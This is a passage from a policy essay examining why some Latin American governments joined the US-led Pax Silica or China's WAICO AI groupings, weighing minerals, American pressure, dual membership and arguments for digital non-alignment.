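Minerals explain Washington's interest in the region better than they explain which countries joined Pax Silica. The Elcano Royal Institute, a Spanish think tank, lists Chile and Peru among the few countries where the extraction and refining of the chip industry's raw materials are concentrated. Chile has joined, but Peru has not, and neither has Brazil, which has the second-largest known reserves of rare earths. Costa Rica and El Salvador have joined, though they have no comparable minerals.

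Minerals and ideology together would predict that Bolivia joined, since it has the world's largest known lithium resources and its president attended the March summit. One possible reason it did not is that it has never produced much lithium, and its existing contracts are with Chinese and Russian companies. Without a working lithium industry, it can't contribute much to a supply chain in the next few years.

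### Did American pressure produce the signatures?

Latinoamérica21, a site that publishes analysis by Latin American scholars, argues that the Trump administration has used coercion to capture the region's digital markets. It says Washington first seeks compulsory agreements and acts unilaterally where it cannot get them. Its main examples of these agreements are the "reciprocal trade" deals of early 2026 with Argentina, Ecuador, El Salvador and Guatemala.

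Those trade agreements do not predict who joined Pax Silica. Of the four countries that signed one, Argentina and El Salvador joined, but Ecuador and Guatemala did not. Chile, Costa Rica, Panama and Paraguay joined without signing one. If the agreements carried a hidden obligation to join, Washington did not enforce it on Ecuador or Guatemala.

Other kinds of pressure are easier to document. Washington revoked the visas of Chilean officials over the cable, and Trump threatened to take back the Panama Canal. Both governments later moved closer to the United States. But the Chilean officials belonged to a government that was about to leave office, and Kast was more favourable to Washington from the start. Panama is the stronger case, because Mulino was president before, during and after the threats.

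Brazil had the opposite reaction. After Trump imposed tariffs and sanctioned a Brazilian Supreme Court judge in 2025, Brazil looked for ways to rely less on American technology. Unlike Panama, it has a large economy, sells most of its exports outside the United States and has a president who can win votes by standing up to Washington. The same threat can therefore bring one country closer to Washington and push another away, so pressure alone can't fully explain their choices.

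Argentina received help more than threats. The US Treasury announced talks on a swap line in September 2025, when Milei's government was short of dollars, and signed it in October. Four months later Argentina promised the United States priority for its minerals. Milei had wanted closer relations with Washington before he took office, so the money probably affected the timing and terms more than the direction of his foreign policy. A critic could still call this pressure, since a government that needs a loan is in a poor position to refuse.

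### Countries in both groups

Kazakhstan is the usual example of a country that belongs to both Pax Silica and WAICO. Zhaslan Madiyev, its deputy prime minister and minister for AI, signed the WAICO agreement at the July ceremony, according to the Chinese foreign ministry.

The evidence that Kazakhstan also joined Pax Silica is less direct. Voronoi's *The AI Cold War* (2026), a graphic published in August, lists Kazakhstan as the leading example of a state that joined both groups. The graphic is not very reliable, though. It puts Vietnam "on the sidelines" four weeks after Vietnam signed the WAICO agreement, and it gives roughly ninety as the number of countries that had chosen a side, when the two groups had only about 60 members between them. At the June summit, Helberg announced an economic security zone in Kazakhstan. This is better evidence of membership, although a country could host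 such a zone without joining.

If Kazakhstan did join both Pax Silica and the World AI Cooperation Organization, neither the United States nor China was insisting on an exclusive choice in July. No Latin American government is known to have tried to join both, and Washington might object if one did. It may be more tolerant of Kazakhstan, which borders Russia and China and has balanced outside powers since its independence in 1991, than of countries in its own region.

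*Who moves next in the global AI race?*, an article on the political science blog The Loop, predicts that the European Union will stay in Pax Silica while continuing to regulate AI and build its own technology. It calls this outcome "managed duality" and adds that nobody knows how the other members will come to view it.

Such combinations are possible partly because the two groups work on different parts of AI. *China promotes AI sovereignty and open models*, published by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, interprets WAICO as a response to Pax Silica but says WAICO focuses "higher up the tech stack", closer to software than to minerals and chips. A country could sell copper to one group's factories and run the other group's models without any technical conflict.

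*WAICO confronts Pax Silica* (Shkurti Özdemir, 2026) argues more broadly that governments are managing their dependence at each level, from critical minerals to legal norms, and do not have to choose a side. Brazil fits this description well, since it uses American cloud services and Chinese telecoms equipment and has a data protection law modelled on Europe's. Cuba does not, because American sanctions have already removed most of its choices.

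García-Herrero (2026), in *The Asymmetric Fracture of Global AI*, is more willing to speak of a break, but only in hardware. She argues that governments can use policy to separate hardware supply chains, but that software crosses borders too easily for a clean separation. For example, a university in Santiago can download a Chinese open-weight model without anyone's permission, whereas customs officers can stop a shipment of chips.

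"Split" reasonably describes what is happening to advanced chips, but it is misleading for Latin America as a whole, because about half of the region's people live in countries that have signed neither text, and even the members of Pax Silica use technology from both powers.

### The American push for a choice

In August there were signs that Washington wanted governments to choose. On 14 August Reuters revealed a draft State Department letter to the 35 countries that had signed the AI Opportunity Statement, according to Francisco de La Espriella's La Prensa column *Pax Silica vs WAICO* (2026), which presents the rivalry as a cold war over AI. The recipients would include Argentina and Chile, which had already signed up to American plans. The letter was therefore addressed to governments already friendly to Washington, and non-signatories would not receive it directly.

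The draft is not yet policy, and no Latin American government is known to have changed its technology purchases because of it. It still matters for hedging. In June a government could sign an American text and keep buying from Chinese suppliers. If Washington made its support depend on avoiding Chinese AI, Chile would find it harder to keep combining security alignment with open trade.

Three days after the Reuters report, the political scientist Ian Bremmer criticised the idea of making countries choose between American and Chinese technology. In GZERO Media's *US plan to divide the world's AI alliances?* (2026), he called Pax Silica "good" and "overdue" but questioned whether the United States should tie it to that choice. He argued that many governments already worry about depending too much on Washington, and that Trump's policies might not have "staying power".

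The Supreme Court's February ruling on tariffs and the brief suspension of foreign access to Anthropic's models in June support the point about staying power. CEIAS, a Central European institute that studies Asia, also sees "confusing and rapidly changing" American policies as part of the background to WAICO's appeal. It is not very impressed by WAICO itself, which so far seems mostly to group together AI projects that China was already running with individual countries.

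A simple calculation shows how pressure could backfire. Suppose that a government sees a 10 per cent chance each year of losing access to American AI, that the loss would cost it $1 billion, and that a Chinese alternative would prevent half of the damage. These figures are invented, but the method applies to any country:

- The alternative is worth 0.10 × 0.5 × $1 billion, or $50 million a year.
- If it costs $20 million a year to maintain, Washington would need to impose a penalty of more than $30 million a year to make the government give it up.
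- If American threats raised the perceived risk of a cut-off to 20 per cent, the alternative would be worth $100 million, and the penalty would have to exceed $80 million.

In this example, pressure works only if the penalty grows faster than the fear it creates. A promise of reliable access could work better because it would make the Chinese alternative less valuable.

The argument for pressing Latin American governments over Chinese technology is about security. Washington can hardly share its most sensitive technology with a country whose networks it believes China can enter, and American companies may refuse to invest there. *The Battle for Latin America's AI Future* (Americas Quarterly, 2026) recommends that the United States pursue "strategic displacement" of Chinese technology in the region and offer credible alternatives. Offering alternatives would be the more expensive part, since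 Chinese companies often provide financing and construction as well as equipment.

Price is another obstacle. Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026) reports that Kimi K3, an open-weight Chinese model, ranked behind only two of Anthropic's Claude models on one index in August and cost much less to run than the leading American systems. The paper describes such advantages as the foundation of China's AI diplomacy. A ministry with a small budget would need a strong reason to pay more for an American model, especially after Washington had recently shown it could switch one off.

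Southeast Asia faces a similar choice, and its governments have balanced outside powers since the Cold War. In *ASEAN can still hedge between America and China on AI*, Wong, Babic and Ilovski (2026) argue that these governments can still do so on AI, but need to get better organised first. Their signatures are as divided as Latin America's, with Singapore in Pax Silica and Indonesia, Laos and Vietnam among the WAICO signatories. Protesters marched against Pax Silica in Manila on 13 August, whereas no comparable protest is known in Latin America.

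By late October, the Associated Press's *Countries caught between US, China-led AI blocs* (2026) had described many countries as in a difficult position between the United States and China.

### The argument for digital non-alignment

Some Latin American thinkers want governments to refuse to choose a side. The Argentine economist Eduardo Levy Yeyati argued for "digital non-alignment" in *Latin America's Opportunity in the AI Race*, published in Americas Quarterly in August 2025, before either group existed. Washington had just published a plan for global technological dominance and a programme to export complete packages of American AI, and China had answered with its own plan for global governance. Levy Yeyati warned of a "digital dependency trap" that could determine the region's technological fate for decades.

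"Active non-alignment" is a doctrine that Carlos Fortin, Jorge Heine and Carlos Ominami developed for Latin American foreign policy from 2020. Under it, a government judges each issue by its own interests and may side with Washington on one and Beijing on another. It differs from hedging mainly because the government is open about this approach, whereas a hedging government often benefits from ambiguity. *AI in Latin America* (Benedikter and Cruz Infante, 2026) uses active non-alignment as a framework to review the region's attempts to regulate AI, which it connects to both geopolitics and social concerns.

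Modern Diplomacy's *Caught in the AI crossfire* (2026) argues that dependence might be worse in AI than in ordinary trade because a state that rebuilds its core functions around foreign infrastructure, standards and platforms gradually loses the ability to set its own policy. For example, a tax agency that runs on one company's cloud cannot easily move, even if the price rises or the company's government changes the rules. The danger is the same whether the supplier is American or Chinese.

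Non-alignment in AI would therefore require a government to have contracts that let it move its data to another supplier, staff who can run open models, and some computing power of its own. Mexico and Peru have joined neither group, but that alone does not make them non-aligned in this sense. Brazil has come closer than either, although it has signed with China.

The main difficulty is cost. Latam-GPT, one of the best-known attempts at a Latin American alternative, is an open language model that Chile's national AI centre developed with institutions across the region. It builds on a Meta model, and its developers used Amazon's cloud. The project gives Latin America skills and a model suited to its languages and culture, but the region still depends on American companies.

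Few countries in the region can afford a large computing centre alone. Cooperation could spread the cost, but it would be hard to organise. CELAC, the bloc that includes every Latin American country, works by consensus, and its members now include close partners of both Washington and Beijing. A smaller group with a practical purpose, such as sharing a supercomputer, might manage better because its members would not have to agree about China first.
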